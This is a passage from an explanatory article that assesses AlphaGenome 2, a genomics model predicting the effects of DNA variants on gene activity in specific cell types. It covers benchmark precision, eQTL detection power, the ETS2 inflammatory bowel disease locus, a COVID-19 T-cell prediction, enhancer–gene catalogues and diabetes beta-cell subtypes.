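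On that reading, 43% is higher than 30% because the task is easier. Every variant in a test of direction is already a known eQTL, so the model does not have to distinguish it from controls. A geneticist who has good evidence that a variant affects a gene, but doesn't know whether it raises or lowers the gene's expression, could expect help from the model more often than one still looking for the variant.

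### What a high or low score is worth

Precision depends on the mix of variants in the benchmark as well as on the model. For example, if the benchmark had 1,000 causal variants and 1,000 controls, the 33 false picks would mean a false-positive rate of 3.3%, so about one control in 30 would pass the threshold.

At a real locus, there are usually many more harmless variants than causal ones. If there are 19 non-causal variants for every causal one, then 1,000 causal variants come with 19,000 others. The model still finds 300 of the causal ones, but 3.3% of 19,000 is about 633 false picks. Precision becomes:

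$$\frac{300}{300 + 633} \approx 0.32$$

With the same model and threshold, only about a third of the picks would be right. If the benchmark itself had 19 controls per causal variant, the model could select only 33 of 19,000 controls, or about 0.18%, to reach 90% precision. Its high scores would then be far stronger evidence that a variant is causal than in the balanced case.

The invented diabetes locus from earlier shows what this means for a single decision. Fine-mapping gave D a probability of 0.30 and C a probability of 0.41. Suppose that D passes the threshold in beta cells and the other six candidates do not. With the balanced benchmark's error rates, 30% of causal variants pass, compared with 3.3% of the others, so passing is about nine times as likely for a causal variant. Failing is only slightly less likely for a causal variant (70%) than for another one (96.7%), a ratio of 0.72.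 Each candidate's probability can be multiplied by the ratio for its result and then rescaled:

$$P(D) = \frac{0.30 \times 9}{0.30 \times 9 + 0.70 \times 0.72} \approx 0.84$$

Here 0.70 is the combined probability of the other six candidates. D's probability rises from 30% to 84% and overtakes C's. This assumes that the model can detect the causal variant at a disease locus as easily as a causal variant in the benchmark, that the researcher chose the right cell type, and that each candidate's score gives separate evidence.

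If none of the seven passes, every probability is multiplied by 0.72, and rescaling returns them all to their original values. This will be the more common outcome at this threshold, because the model misses 70% of causal variants. A low score from AlphaGenome 2 is therefore a poor reason to drop a candidate, although a high score can be a good reason to test one first.

### Specialised models and unseen datasets

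Other groups have built models specifically for single-cell data, such as *scooby*, which predicts gene activity and chromatin accessibility in individual cells from DNA sequence. A specialised model can learn the details of one dataset, including cell types missing from a general model's training data, so one might expect it to do best on that dataset.

Gayoso and colleagues found that AlphaGenome 2 predicted the effects of eQTLs better than models other researchers had designed specifically for single-cell data, even when those models had trained on the target dataset. One plausible reason is that a model trained on one study learns what a stretch of DNA does in only a few kinds of cell. AlphaGenome 2 could apply what it had learned from one study, for example about a binding site, to cells in another. Distilling eight models into one probably helped too.

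The researchers then tested AlphaGenome 2 on datasets that were not used to train it. The cell encoder created each condition from the newly measured cells, without fine-tuning. AlphaGenome 2 again outperformed models trained directly on those datasets. Europa Press reports in *Google presenta AlphaGenome 2, un modelo que predice el impacto del ADN* (2026) that, according to Google, a few dozen cells are enough to match or beat such models.

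This result matters for small laboratories because a few dozen cells are far too few to train a model, and a few patients are too few to find eQTLs. If the result holds for other tissues, a group that has sequenced cells from three biopsies could still study how a variant acts in those cells.

However, a dataset can be new to the model without containing new kinds of cell. Public collections already include large numbers of T cells, monocytes and other blood cells from many studies, so the model may have been trained on cells similar to those in a new blood cohort. Good performance on such a cohort shows that the model works with new donors and another laboratory's methods, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a cell type that no earlier study has sampled.

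Data from a study of a COVID-19 mRNA vaccine come closer to testing the model on a new cell state. Лищук (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2* that the model distinguished activated T cells from resting ones in these data without retraining. The encoder evidently preserves this difference. Distinguishing the two states is still much easier than predicting what a one-letter change in DNA does in each, because activation changes the activity of many genes at once.

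### What fine-mapped blood eQTLs can test

The benchmark's labels contain errors, which tend to make a good model look worse than it is. If the variants labelled causal have an average posterior probability of 0.95, about 50 in every 1,000 are not the true cause of their eQTL. A perfect model would give those 50 low scores and reach a recall of only 95%. Some controls may also affect a gene too weakly for the study to detect, and a correct high score for one of these would count as a false pick. These errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 16%, because both models were tested on the same labels.

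The selection of variants is a bigger concern because it may inflate the models' scores. Fine-mapping gives a high posterior probability mainly to variants that have strong effects and are closely correlated with few other variants. Strong effects on a gene should also be easier to predict from sequence. Recall could therefore be lower than 30% among the many eQTLs that fine-mapping cannot resolve, which are the ones geneticists most need help with.

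A single recall figure also doesn't clearly show how well the model distinguishes cell types, because many variants affect a gene in several related types of immune cell. If a variant acts equally in all 28 types, a model that treated the types as identical could score it correctly 28 times. A stricter test would use only variants that measurably act in one type but not in a close relative, which would serve as the control. The improvement over AlphaGenome 1 suggests that AlphaGenome 2 does better on such variants, since telling similar cells apart was AlphaGenome 1's main weakness, but the overall figure mixes them with easier ones.

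All of these cells come from blood, so TenK10K is useful for autoimmune diseases but less so for diseases that arise elsewhere. It lacks the pancreatic islets, fat cells and neurons involved in type 2 diabetes. Even for an immune disease, some of the important cells may be in the affected organ. *Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk* describes a search for eQTLs in separate cell types for inflammatory bowel disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. The researchers proposed genes for more than half of the known loci. Some act in myeloid cells, which include monocytes and macrophages. Others, including *MYC*, act in the stem and progenitor cells that renew the gut lining. Testing the model on blood cells does not measure how well it predicts effects in those stem and progenitor cells.

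Benchmarks are also limited by their donors, because they can include only variants that enough donors carry, and variant frequencies differ between populations. Newzroom dot Africa cites a 2025 review which found that more than 90% of published GWAS were of people of European descent, and notes that Google DeepMind's documentation does not specify how many of AlphaGenome 2's cell profiles came from people of African ancestry. The model's input is DNA sequence, not ancestry, so it can make predictions for variants that are uncommon in Europe. But researchers have fewer measured effects for checking predictions about variants found mainly in Africa.

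### From eQTLs to disease variants

Even if AlphaGenome 2 predicted every eQTL in TenK10K perfectly, it could still fail at many disease loci, because eQTL studies and GWAS detect systematically different kinds of variants.

Mostafavi and colleagues (2023) described these differences in *Systematic differences in discovery of genetic effects on gene expression and complex traits*. The eQTLs they examined clustered close to the starts of genes, while GWAS variants were more spread out. Genes near GWAS hits also tended to have important functions and complex regulation, with different enhancers controlling them in different tissues. The activity of genes with eQTLs could more often vary without much harm.

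Natural selection may explain why an eQTL study can miss variants that a GWAS detects. If halving a gene's activity makes people seriously ill, carriers of a variant with that effect will have fewer children on average, so the variant will stay rare. The common variants near such a gene mostly have small effects or act only in particular cells. An eQTL study of 2,000 donors will miss most of them, but a GWAS of two million people can still detect them because a small change in an important gene's activity can slightly alter the risk of disease.

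The arithmetic of an eQTL study shows how this selects the variants. Let *p* be a variant's frequency, *N* the number of donors and β the change in the gene's activity per copy of the variant, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between donors). For a variant with a modest effect, the expected strength of the signal is roughly:

$$z \approx |\beta|\sqrt{2p(1-p)N}$$

A signal needs a *z* of around 5 to stand out among the very large number of variants and genes that such a study tests. For a study with 1,925 donors, three invented variants give:

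| Variant | Frequency | Effect per copy (β) | Expected *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, strong | 30% | 0.30 | 8.5 |
| Common, weak | 30% | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Rare, strong | 0.5% | 0.30 | 1.3 |

Only the common, strong variant is likely to enter a benchmark. TenK10K can detect rare variants, but the rare variant in the table would need an effect about four times as large for TenK10K to detect it. The published recall of 30% therefore applies mostly to variants like the one in the first row, while many GWAS variants are probably more like the one in the second.

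A good counterargument is that a sequence-to-function model can score a variant however rare it is. The variants in the first and third rows have the same effect on the gene, so the model is about equally likely to identify either one, even though the eQTL study can detect only the first. If the model learned how enhancers work, rather than which variants tend to be eQTLs, its success on detectable variants should partly carry over to undetectable ones. The model was not trained on eQTL examples, which supports this argument.

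The argument is strongest for rare variants with large effects and for variants that act in cells nobody has sampled from enough donors. It is much weaker for the second row. AlphaGenome 2 can score a common, weak variant, but the correct score would be small and therefore hard to separate from the model's errors. The threshold for 90% precision would probably exclude such a variant.

Some of the gap between eQTLs and disease variants may also exist because older studies measured whole tissues. *federated single cell qtl meta analysis reveals novel disease mechanisms* (2026) combines 12 blood-cell datasets covering 2,032 people and 2.5 million cells. It reports eQTLs for 6,592 genes in six types of immune cell. A much larger bulk study, with 43,301 blood samples, had missed 42% of these eQTLs. The missed eQTLs were more strongly enriched at disease loci than those it had found.

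The study of inflammatory bowel disease supports the same conclusion. Its cell-type eQTLs were more than 3.5 times as likely as tissue-level eQTLs to colocalise with loci for the disease, meaning that the two signals appeared to share a causal variant. Like GWAS variants, they also lay farther from gene starts than bulk eQTLs do, were more often in enhancers and were less likely to affect the nearest gene. A single-cell benchmark such as TenK10K is therefore more relevant to disease than the bulk benchmarks used to test earlier models.

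Larger samples would also help. *An atlas of single-cell eQTLs dissects autoimmune disease genes* (2025) presents a method that treats each bulk eQTL as a weighted sum of the effects in the tissue's cell types. By combining OneK1K with a large bulk dataset, the researchers found 586% more eQTLs and matched the power of a study four times the size of OneK1K. They used the results to study 14 immune-related disorders. Many effects were evidently present in OneK1K's cells but too weak to detect with 982 donors. As such studies grow, benchmarks will include more variants with weak effects, and researchers will be able to measure directly how far recall falls as effects get smaller.

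## Two disease loci: ETS2 in gut macrophages and severe COVID-19 in activated T cells

Benchmark scores are averages over thousands of variants, but a geneticist usually has to explain one locus at a time. Google DeepMind tried AlphaGenome 2 on two disease loci. One affects inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), and a London laboratory had already identified its variant, gene and cell type, so the model's predictions could be checked against those findings. The other affects the risk of severe COVID-19, and the model predicted the cell state in which the variant has its largest effect.

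### A gene desert on chromosome 21

The IBD locus lies in the 21q22 region of chromosome 21, in a gene desert, a stretch of DNA with no protein-coding genes. People who carry the common version of this stretch have a higher risk of five inflammatory diseases, including both forms of IBD (Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis), ankylosing spondylitis, which affects the spine, and Takayasu's arteritis, which affects large arteries. According to *The role of ETS2 in macrophage inflammation*, an explanation came more than ten years after the locus was first linked to disease.

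The explanation came from James Lee's group at the Francis Crick Institute. In *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2*, Stankey, Bourges and colleagues (2024) note that GWAS had found more than 240 loci for IBD, but researchers had worked out the mechanism at fewer than ten.

They first compared the diseases' association signals at this locus, which matched closely enough to suggest the same causal variant or variants. Since all the diseases involve the immune system, they then looked for an enhancer that immune cells use. Using the enhancer mark H3K27ac, they found one in monocytes and in macrophages, which develop from monocytes.

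Earlier studies had proposed three nearby genes, *PSMG1*, *BRWD1* and *ETS2*. *ETS2* is the farthest, about 290,000 letters away, but the DNA folds so that the locus touches the start of the gene. Carriers of the risk version also have more *ETS2* RNA in their monocytes. To test the connection, the researchers used CRISPR–Cas9 gene editing to cut the 1,850-letter enhancer out of monocytes from four donors, then grew the cells in a mixture of signals that mimics chronic inflammation. In unedited cells, this treatment raises the activity of all three genes. Without the enhancer, the activity of *PSMG1* and *BRWD1* rose as usual, but that of *ETS2* rose far less.

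That experiment identified the gene but not the variant, because it removed the whole enhancer. Fine-mapping had left seven candidates, all within 2,000 letters of one another and too tightly correlated to separate. The group therefore ran a massively parallel reporter assay in macrophages from eight donors, testing short overlapping pieces of DNA that covered the region and included both versions of each variant. Only one stretch, 442 letters long, acted as an enhancer, and it contained three of the seven candidates. Two of these had no effect on the output, while the third, rs2836882, had the strongest effect of all seven. The risk letter, a G, increased the output, which agrees with the higher *ETS2* activity in carriers.

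The variant lies where a transcription factor called PU.1 binds in macrophages. PU.1 can open up packed DNA so that other proteins can reach it. Some people have the G on only one copy of chromosome 21, so researchers can compare the two copies inside the same cells. PU.1 bound more than four times as strongly to the copy with the G, and the DNA around the G was more open. In macrophages from people with two copies of the G, H3K27ac across the locus was about 2.5 times as strong as in macrophages from people with none.

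The case is strong because the reporter assay tests the letter apart from its neighbours and the comparison of natural chromosomes tests it in its usual surroundings. Stankey and colleagues still call rs2836882 the "putative causal variant". Changing only that letter in its natural place would be the most direct proof.

### From ETS2 to inflammation and a possible drug

*ETS2* encodes a transcription factor, and earlier studies gave conflicting results on whether it promotes or restrains inflammation. Lee's group disrupted the gene in monocytes from human donors. The cells survived and still developed into macrophages, but they released much less of the inflammatory signals IL-6, IL-8 and IL-1β. They also engulfed fewer particles and made less tissue-damaging reactive oxygen.

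The researchers also did the opposite experiment, adding *ETS2* RNA to resting macrophages. This is closer to what happens in carriers, who have too much *ETS2* activity. The same inflammatory processes increased, and more RNA produced a larger increase. The treated cells came to resemble macrophages from the intestines of people with Crohn's disease.

Stankey and colleagues also asked whether other IBD loci involve the same pathway. More than 20 of the genes that became less active when they disrupted *ETS2* were already associated with IBD risk. As a check, they compared the 241 IBD loci with 5 million randomly chosen sets of matched variants. None of the random sets overlapped more strongly with the genes ETS2 regulates than the IBD loci did.

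No existing drug blocks ETS2, so the researchers searched a database of how about 6,000 small molecules change gene activity in cell lines for ones that mimic the loss of *ETS2*. The largest group was MEK inhibitors, which block a signalling protein upstream of ETS2. Doctors already prescribe them for some non-inflammatory diseases. In gut biopsies from people with active, untreated IBD, a MEK inhibitor reduced the release of inflammatory signals about as much as infliximab, a standard treatment. The experiment used ten samples in a dish, so it justifies further study but does not come close to proving that the approach would help patients. MEK also has functions in other tissues, and long-term use of the inhibitors can cause side effects. Attaching the drug to an antibody that delivers it to macrophages might avoid this problem.

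### What AlphaGenome 2 returned

Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 the seven candidate variants. 文婷 (2026) reports in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* that the model identified the correct one and predicted which gene it affects and in which immune cells. Лищук adds that the predicted effect was excessive *ETS2* activity in gut macrophages.

| Question | AlphaGenome 2 | Experiments by Lee's group |
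|---|---|---|
| Which of the seven variants? | rs2836882 | rs2836882 |
| Which gene? | *ETS2* | *ETS2*, but not *PSMG1* or *BRWD1* |
| In which direction? | The risk letter raises its activity | The same |
| In which cells? | Gut macrophages | Macrophages grown from blood monocytes |

The two results differ slightly on the cell type. Lee's group studied the variant in blood monocytes and the macrophages grown from them, which are much easier to obtain than gut macrophages. Their evidence from the gut is that inflammatory macrophages and monocytes are more abundant there in Crohn's disease and have high *ETS2* activity. The variant therefore probably acts in gut macrophages too, but the experiments did not measure its effect there.

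This locus would have been hard to resolve with simple rules. Choosing the nearest gene gives the wrong answer, because *ETS2* is the most distant of the three genes. Distance doesn't help distinguish the seven variants either, because they lie so close together. A search for known binding sites could also miss rs2836882, which is not in a standard PU.1 sequence.

The sign of the score is easy to misread at a locus like this one, where the risk letter is the common one. About 75% of chromosomes in Europeans carry it, and more than 90% in Africans. The reference genome usually has the common letter, so the alternative letter here is probably protective. The raw score for *ETS2* would then be negative, because switching to the alternative letter lowers the gene's activity. A researcher who assumed the alternative letter is always harmful would conclude that the disease comes from too little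 *ETS2*, and would look for a drug that raises its activity when patients need one that lowers it.

AlphaGenome 2 could also underestimate the effect. Stankey and colleagues found that the ETS2 protein binds to the enhancer of its own gene, and their experiments suggest a feedback loop in which more ETS2 makes the enhancer more active. AlphaGenome 2 uses the same description of the cell for both letters, so its prediction cannot include the extra activity from such a loop.

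### Thirty minutes and a year and a half

文婷 reports that Lee told *Nature* the model had calculated in 30 minutes an answer that had taken his group a year and a half of experiments. The comparison seems fair for the choice among seven variants, because a laboratory that had the prediction at the start could have tested rs2836882 first.

The half hour does not include the large GWAS and fine-mapping needed to find the seven candidates, and it covers only part of what the group discovered. AlphaGenome 2 predicts that the risk letter raises *ETS2* activity, but it does not predict how much IL-6 a cell releases, how well it engulfs particles, or what a MEK inhibitor does to a biopsy. The group had to disrupt and overexpress the gene to learn that higher activity makes macrophages inflammatory. From the model's prediction alone, a drug developer would know to look at *ETS2* but not whether to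 block it, especially since earlier studies had described the gene as both pro- and anti-inflammatory.

The prediction would also have needed checking. The researchers would probably still have deleted the enhancer, and they would still have wanted to compare the two letters in macrophages. They might not have had to adapt the reporter assay to macrophages and test all seven candidates. That could have saved them months, which is valuable but much less than a year and a half.

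### How much a known answer can prove

Lee's group published its findings in June 2024, more than two years before the release of AlphaGenome 2, so the people who ran the demonstration already knew the right answer.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. A random guess among seven variants, three genes and two directions has a one in 42 chance of getting all three right. A map of macrophage enhancers would rule out the four variants outside the 442 letters, raising the chance to one in 18.

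A bigger problem is the choice of locus. Suppose that eight IBD loci have known answers and that a model has a 30% chance of getting each one right. The probability that it succeeds at one or more of them is:

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

A company that tried this model on eight loci could almost always find a successful example to present. Even a model that was right only 10% of the time would have a 57% chance of at least one success. This does not imply that Google DeepMind tried eight loci and kept the best. Its researchers could also have chosen this locus because it is famous and unusually well understood. But a well-understood locus tends to be easier to predict. Here the variant is common, it changes PU.1 binding more than fourfold, and its effect on *ETS2* is large enough to detect in resting monocytes. Many other loci have none of these advantages.

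Knowing the answer can also influence how researchers read the output. If there are ten genes near the locus and 200 conditions, seven variants produce 14,000 scores for gene activity alone, and some of the large scores will be errors. A researcher who already knows about macrophages can go straight to the macrophage scores and find the expected result. One who doesn't know needs a rule, set in advance, for deciding which large scores to believe. The rule might be to take the largest change in any gene that is clearly active in the cell type, and to make no prediction if two variants score nearly the same.

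### What the model could have learned about the locus in training

AlphaGenome 2 learns from DNA and molecular measurements, so it could not have learned the answer from the 2024 article as a chatbot might. Its training data could still have contained part of the answer. Macrophages live in almost every organ, so the organism-wide atlases that Gayoso and colleagues used would include them, and a measurement of open chromatin covers all the chromosomes. Unless the researchers withheld this part of chromosome 21 from training, the data probably showed that the enhancer is open and *ETS2* is active in macrophages.

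The prediction about cells is therefore the least surprising of the four. The model may have partly memorized which cells use this stretch of DNA from its training data. Training could also have helped it identify the gene, since the data included maps of which stretches of DNA come into contact, but the model still had to link the enhancer to *ETS2* specifically.

The model could not have memorized the variant in this way. The reference genome has only one letter at each of the seven positions, so the measurements at this locus could not show what happens when one of those letters changes. The model had to infer the effect and its direction from patterns learned across the genome, such as what tends to strengthen or weaken PU.1 binding. Its choice of rs2836882 and its prediction that the G raises *ETS2* activity are the most convincing parts of the demonstration, and fine-mapping could not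 provide either.

To measure how much memorisation contributed, Google DeepMind could train a version of the model without this region of chromosome 21 and score the seven variants again. If the new version still favoured rs2836882 in macrophages, general rules about DNA would be enough to explain the result.

### A prospective version of the test

For a prospective test, researchers could choose 20 unresolved IBD loci by a fixed rule, such as having between three and ten candidate variants. They would publish the model's predicted variant, gene, direction and cell type for each locus before starting any experiments. They would include loci without a clear prediction in the total.

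Laboratories that had not seen the predictions would then edit every candidate variant in the relevant cells. Editing only the top-ranked variants would reveal some wrong picks but miss cases where another variant at the same locus had a larger effect. The researchers would also score two baselines: AlphaGenome 1 and a simple rule, such as choosing the variant in the most open DNA and the gene nearest to it. Without this comparison, a good result could mean only that the loci were easy to predict.

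Testing AlphaGenome 2 at twenty loci would allow an estimate of its success rate, which a single successful locus cannot provide, but the estimate would be rough. If the model was right at 12 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 81%.

Such a project would be expensive. With seven candidates per locus, it would need 140 separate edits, and some of the relevant cells are hard to grow or edit. Researchers could get part of the benefit more cheaply by using the scores that Gayoso and colleagues have already computed for nearly 7 million variants. When a laboratory works out a new locus, anyone can compare the result with the model's earlier prediction. This is a fair test only if the laboratory didn't use the scores to choose which variant to study and people count the failures as well as the successes.

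### A COVID-19 variant in resting and activated T cells

The second case comes from the COVID-19 mRNA vaccine study in which AlphaGenome 2 distinguished activated T cells from resting ones. When T cells recognise the vaccine's protein, they become activated, multiplying and switching on many genes, including some for transcription factors that are scarce in resting T cells. According to Лищук, the model predicted that a variant associated with severe COVID-19 disturbs gene activity more strongly in activated cells than in resting ones.

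This pattern is plausible because a variant in a binding site for one of those transcription factors would have little effect in a resting cell. Newzroom dot Africa mentions infection and vaccination as states in which such hidden effects could appear. However, Лищук does not name the variant or the gene, or say how much the effect differs between the two states. An effect would be "stronger" in activated cells if it scored 0.6 there and 0.03 in resting cells, which would suggest a switch, but also if it scored 0.12 and 0.10, a difference that would hardly matter.

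Measurements that average over all T cells could easily miss an effect like this. Suppose 5% of a person's T cells are activated, and a variant raises a gene's activity by 50% in those cells but has no effect in the rest. The change in the average depends on how active the gene is in each state. The table shows this for two invented genes.

| | Gene equally active in both states | Gene active mainly after activation |
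|---|---|---|
| Activity in resting cells | 10 | 1 |
| Activity in activated cells, without the variant | 10 | 20 |
| Activity in activated cells, with the variant | 15 | 30 |
| Average over all T cells, without the variant | 10 | 1.95 |
| Average over all T cells, with the variant | 10.25 | 2.45 |
| Change in the average | 2.5% | 26% |

For the first gene, the change shrinks from 50% to 2.5%, a factor of 20. The number of donors needed to detect an effect grows with the square of that factor, as long as the variation between donors stays the same. A study that could detect the effect in activated cells alone with 100 donors would need about 40,000 to detect it in the average.

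The effect on the second gene looks easier to detect, because activated cells make about half of the gene's RNA, so about half of the effect remains in the average across all cells. But that average also depends on the share of cells that are activated. If a recent infection leaves one donor with 10% activated cells while another has 5%, the first donor's average activity without the variant is 2.9, which is 49% higher than the second's. This difference is larger than the variant's own effect. Such differences even out with enough donors, but they make the signal much noisier.

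Single-cell studies can solve both problems if researchers sort cells by state as well as by type and collect enough activated cells from each donor. Neither problem affects AlphaGenome 2, because its calculation does not use differences between people.

### What would confirm the T-cell prediction

AlphaGenome 2's prediction for *ETS2* matched what Lee's group had already established. Its prediction for severe COVID-19 addresses a more open question, so it would be more useful if correct. It is also weaker evidence that the model works, because Лищук describes no experiment that confirms it.

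The prediction for the COVID-19 variant could reflect the gene's general behaviour rather than a specific effect of the variant. The model might predict larger effects in activated T cells for most variants near the gene, perhaps because it treats all the nearby enhancers as more active there. Scoring a few hundred harmless variants from the same region in both states would show whether the COVID-19 variant stands out.

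Even a correct prediction would leave the link to the disease uncertain. Vaccination activates T cells in people who are mostly well, whereas the GWAS signal comes from people who became seriously ill with an infection. Their T cells receive different signals, especially in inflamed lungs, and severe COVID-19 also involves cells of the lung lining, blood vessels and other parts of the immune system. The variant could change a gene's activity in activated T cells but raise the risk through its effect in another kind of cell. At the *ETS2* locus, the experiments on inflammation linked the gene's activity to disease, and linking the COVID-19 variant to severe disease would require similar experiments.

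The prediction about gene activity would be fairly easy to test, because T cells are plentiful in blood and laboratories routinely activate them. Researchers could take T cells from people who have one copy of each version of the variant, then activate half of each sample and leave the other half at rest. If the gene's RNA contains a second difference that shows which chromosome it came from, they can count the RNA copies from each chromosome. Each cell then serves as its own control, as in the PU.1 comparison on chromosome 21.

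If the variant raises activity by 50% in activated cells and has no effect at rest, about 60% of the RNA copies should come from the variant's chromosome after activation, compared with 50% before. With 1,000 copies counted in each half, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about three percentage points. Other variants on the same chromosome could cause the same imbalance, so the researchers would still have to edit the one letter to be sure it is responsible. But if the share stayed near 50% in both halves, a prediction of an effect that large would be wrong.

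## Genome-wide predictions for trait-associated variants

At the *ETS2* and COVID-19 loci, researchers started from a disease and ran AlphaGenome 2 on variants of interest. Google DeepMind has also run the model in advance on variants that geneticists are likely to ask about. Gayoso and colleagues scored nearly 7 million common and trait-associated variants across hundreds of human cell types, and predicted which distant enhancers control which genes in those cells across the whole genome. According to Лищук, the aim was to give researchers these predictions ready-made.

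### What one entry contains

An entry links a variant to a gene, a direction of effect and a cell type or state. For the invented diabetes locus from earlier, where fine-mapping slightly favoured C over the true causal variant D, a few entries might look like this:

| Variant | Gene | Cell type | Score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Gene 1 | Beta cell | 0.01 |
| D | Gene 1 | Beta cell | −0.42 |
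| D | Gene 1 | Fat cell | −0.02 |
| D | Gene 2 | Beta cell | 0.03 |

In the second row, the model predicts that D's alternative letter lowers the activity of gene 1 by about 25% in beta cells. The other three predicted effects are close to zero. If the GWAS shows that the alternative letter also raises the risk of diabetes, the researcher can test the hypothesis that too little gene 1 activity in beta cells promotes the disease.

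Precomputed scores save users a lot of work, because AlphaGenome 2 handles only one condition at a time. With 7 million variants and, say, 300 conditions, there are 2.1 billion combinations to score. Scoring all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the same conditions would take almost 1,300 times as much computation, which is probably one reason the catalogue concentrates on common and trait-associated variants.

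That selection suits GWAS, whose hits are mostly common variants. It leaves out most rare variants, including those that doctors find in a single family. It also cannot include cells that a laboratory has not yet sequenced. In both cases, researchers have to run the model themselves.

### Which gene an enhancer controls

The variant scores apply to individual variants, while an enhancer–gene link is a prediction that an enhancer helps control a gene in some cell type. A link does not imply that every variant in the enhancer matters. The enhancer near *ETS2* contained three of the seven candidate variants, and only one of them changed the enhancer's output in the reporter assay.

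Earlier methods infer links from measurements. The activity-by-contact model, for example, assumes that an enhancer matters more to a gene if it is highly active and often touches the start of the gene. For enhancer *e* and gene *g*, the score is the enhancer's share of the total:

$$\text{ABC}_{e,g} = \frac{A_e \times C_{e,g}}{\sum_k A_k \times C_{k,g}}$$

*A* is an enhancer's activity, estimated from its histone marks and how open its DNA is, and *C* is how often the enhancer contacts the gene. The sum covers all the enhancers in the surrounding region. An enhancer with an activity of 10 and a contact frequency of 0.2 contributes 2. If all the enhancers together contribute 8, its score is 2/8, or 0.25.

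A sequence-to-function model can estimate the link between an enhancer and a gene without measurements of that enhancer. One way is to predict the gene's activity from the normal sequence, scramble the letters of the enhancer, and predict it again. For example, if one gene's predicted activity falls from 20 to 14 in macrophages while its neighbour's falls from 10 to 9.9, the model links the enhancer to the first gene, with an effect of 30%. If the same scrambling changes nothing in T cells, the link is specific to macrophages. A faster method calculates how sensitive the predicted activity is to small changes at every position, which roughly ranks all the enhancers at once.

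Laboratories can do this experiment in real cells with CRISPR. They use a modified Cas9 protein that no longer cuts DNA and carries a second protein that silences nearby DNA. A short guide RNA directs the pair to an enhancer, and researchers measure which genes become less active. By giving different guides to different cells, they can test thousands of enhancers in one experiment.

Such experiments are the basis of the field's main benchmark. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions* presents ENCODE-rE2G, a model trained on the results of CRISPR experiments. The project's page, *ENCODE-rE2G*, describes a test set of 10,411 pairs of an enhancer-like element and a gene, more than 30,000 fine-mapped eQTLs, and 569 fine-mapped GWAS variants with a likely causal gene. ENCODE-rE2G combines other predictive models with measurements of chromatin and of contacts in the folded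 DNA. Its developers used it to predict more than 13 million links in 352 cell types and tissues, or about 37,000 in each. The IGVF Catalog, a public database, shows a gene's predicted enhancers and cell types, each with a score from 0 to 1.

AlphaGenome 1 was already good at linking enhancers to genes. Nordic Life Science's *Google DeepMind’s new AI reads DNA’s ‘dark genome’* reports that the model matched or beat the best existing tools on 25 of 26 benchmarks, which included enhancer–gene interactions. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 is state of the art at enhancer–gene linking, and that it outperformed both a fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 and specialised single-cell models at linking distant enhancers to their genes.

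Distant enhancers are the right place to look for an improvement. Most enhancers with a detectable effect lie fairly close to their gene, so a rule that favours nearby genes does well on an average enhancer–gene pair. The rule fails at loci like *ETS2*, where the target is the most distant of three genes.

However, the CRISPR tests provide only limited evidence for the accuracy of a catalogue covering hundreds of cell types. Most large CRISPR screens use cell lines that are easy to grow, especially K562, which came from a patient with leukaemia. A method can predict links well in K562 cells and still do poorly in neurons. Silencing can also create a false link by spreading to the start of a nearby gene, or miss a real one if a second enhancer compensates. Because silencing switches off the whole enhancer, which is a much bigger change than replacing one letter, a model could get all 10,411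 pairs right and still misjudge which variant in an enhancer has an effect.

### Type 2 diabetes and two kinds of beta cell

The catalogue has an obvious use in type 2 diabetes, which has 1,289 association signals in several tissues. 文婷 reports that Google DeepMind has applied AlphaGenome 2 to the disease to pick out the more suspicious variants and the cells and genes through which they might act. 文婷 does not name a locus, gene or cell type, so the report contains no prediction as specific as the *ETS2* one to compare with an experiment.

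If the model found causal variants as often for diabetes as it did in the TenK10K benchmark, it would find them for about 390 of the 1,289 diabetes signals. That estimate is probably too high, because the benchmark favours variants with strong effects in blood cells.

Even the right organ and cell type may not be specific enough. In *Integrating genetics with single-cell multiomic measurements across disease states*, Wang, Chiou and colleagues (2023) measured which DNA was open in individual cells of pancreatic islets from 34 donors, of whom 11 had no diabetes, 8 had pre-diabetes and 15 had type 2 diabetes. In beta cells, 6,711 stretches of DNA were more or less open in people with diabetes than in people without it, and 79% of these changed in the same direction in an independent group of donors. The other hormone-producing cells of the islets showed few or no such changes.

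The researchers wanted to know whether every beta cell changes gradually or the mix of cells changes. They trained a classifier to tell from a single beta cell's open DNA whether its donor had diabetes, pre-diabetes or neither. It was right for about 60% of the cells from donors with diabetes and from donors with neither condition, but for only about 5% of those from donors with pre-diabetes. If every cell had changed gradually, the pre-diabetic cells should have had a recognisable profile of their own. Instead, they resembled either diabetic or non-diabetic cells, which suggested that there are two kinds of beta cell and that their proportions shift.

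The first kind, beta-1, made up 67% of beta cells in people without diabetes and 28% in people with it. The second, beta-2, made up 33% and 72%, respectively. The DNA that distinguishes the two was enriched for diabetes risk variants, so the balance between them may help cause the disease as well as result from it.

This creates the same kind of problem for a catalogue as activated T cells do. Suppose a variant raises a gene's activity by 50% in beta-2 cells but has no effect in beta-1 cells, and the gene is otherwise equally active in both. The average effect over all beta cells would be about 16% in people without diabetes and 36% in people with it, so a single entry for "beta cell" would depend on whose cells were in the training data.

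AlphaGenome 2 offers a way around this. Wang and colleagues found that beta-1 and beta-2 cells also differ in gene activity, and confirmed the distinction in single-cell RNA data from three other groups of donors. A researcher could therefore give the cell encoder data from each type in turn and compare a variant's scores. Laboratories could check the largest predicted differences by editing the variant in beta cells and measuring the gene's activity separately in each type.

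The comparison would still miss a variant that changes the balance between beta-1 and beta-2 cells. Wang and colleagues propose that two transcription factors, HNF1A and TCF4, inhibit each other, with HNF1A dominant in beta-1 cells and TCF4 in beta-2 cells. A variant that lowered the activity of *HNF1A* could therefore turn some beta-1 cells into beta-2 cells. It is also unclear which kind a drug should make more common. Beta-2 cells become more common in diabetes, but in people without the disease they released more insulin than beta-1 cells at high glucose. Both kinds work less well in people with diabetes.

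### Matching a whole trait to cell types

An enrichment analysis showed that diabetes variants cluster in the DNA that distinguishes beta-1 from beta-2 cells. Stratified LD score regression is one of the most common methods for this kind of analysis.

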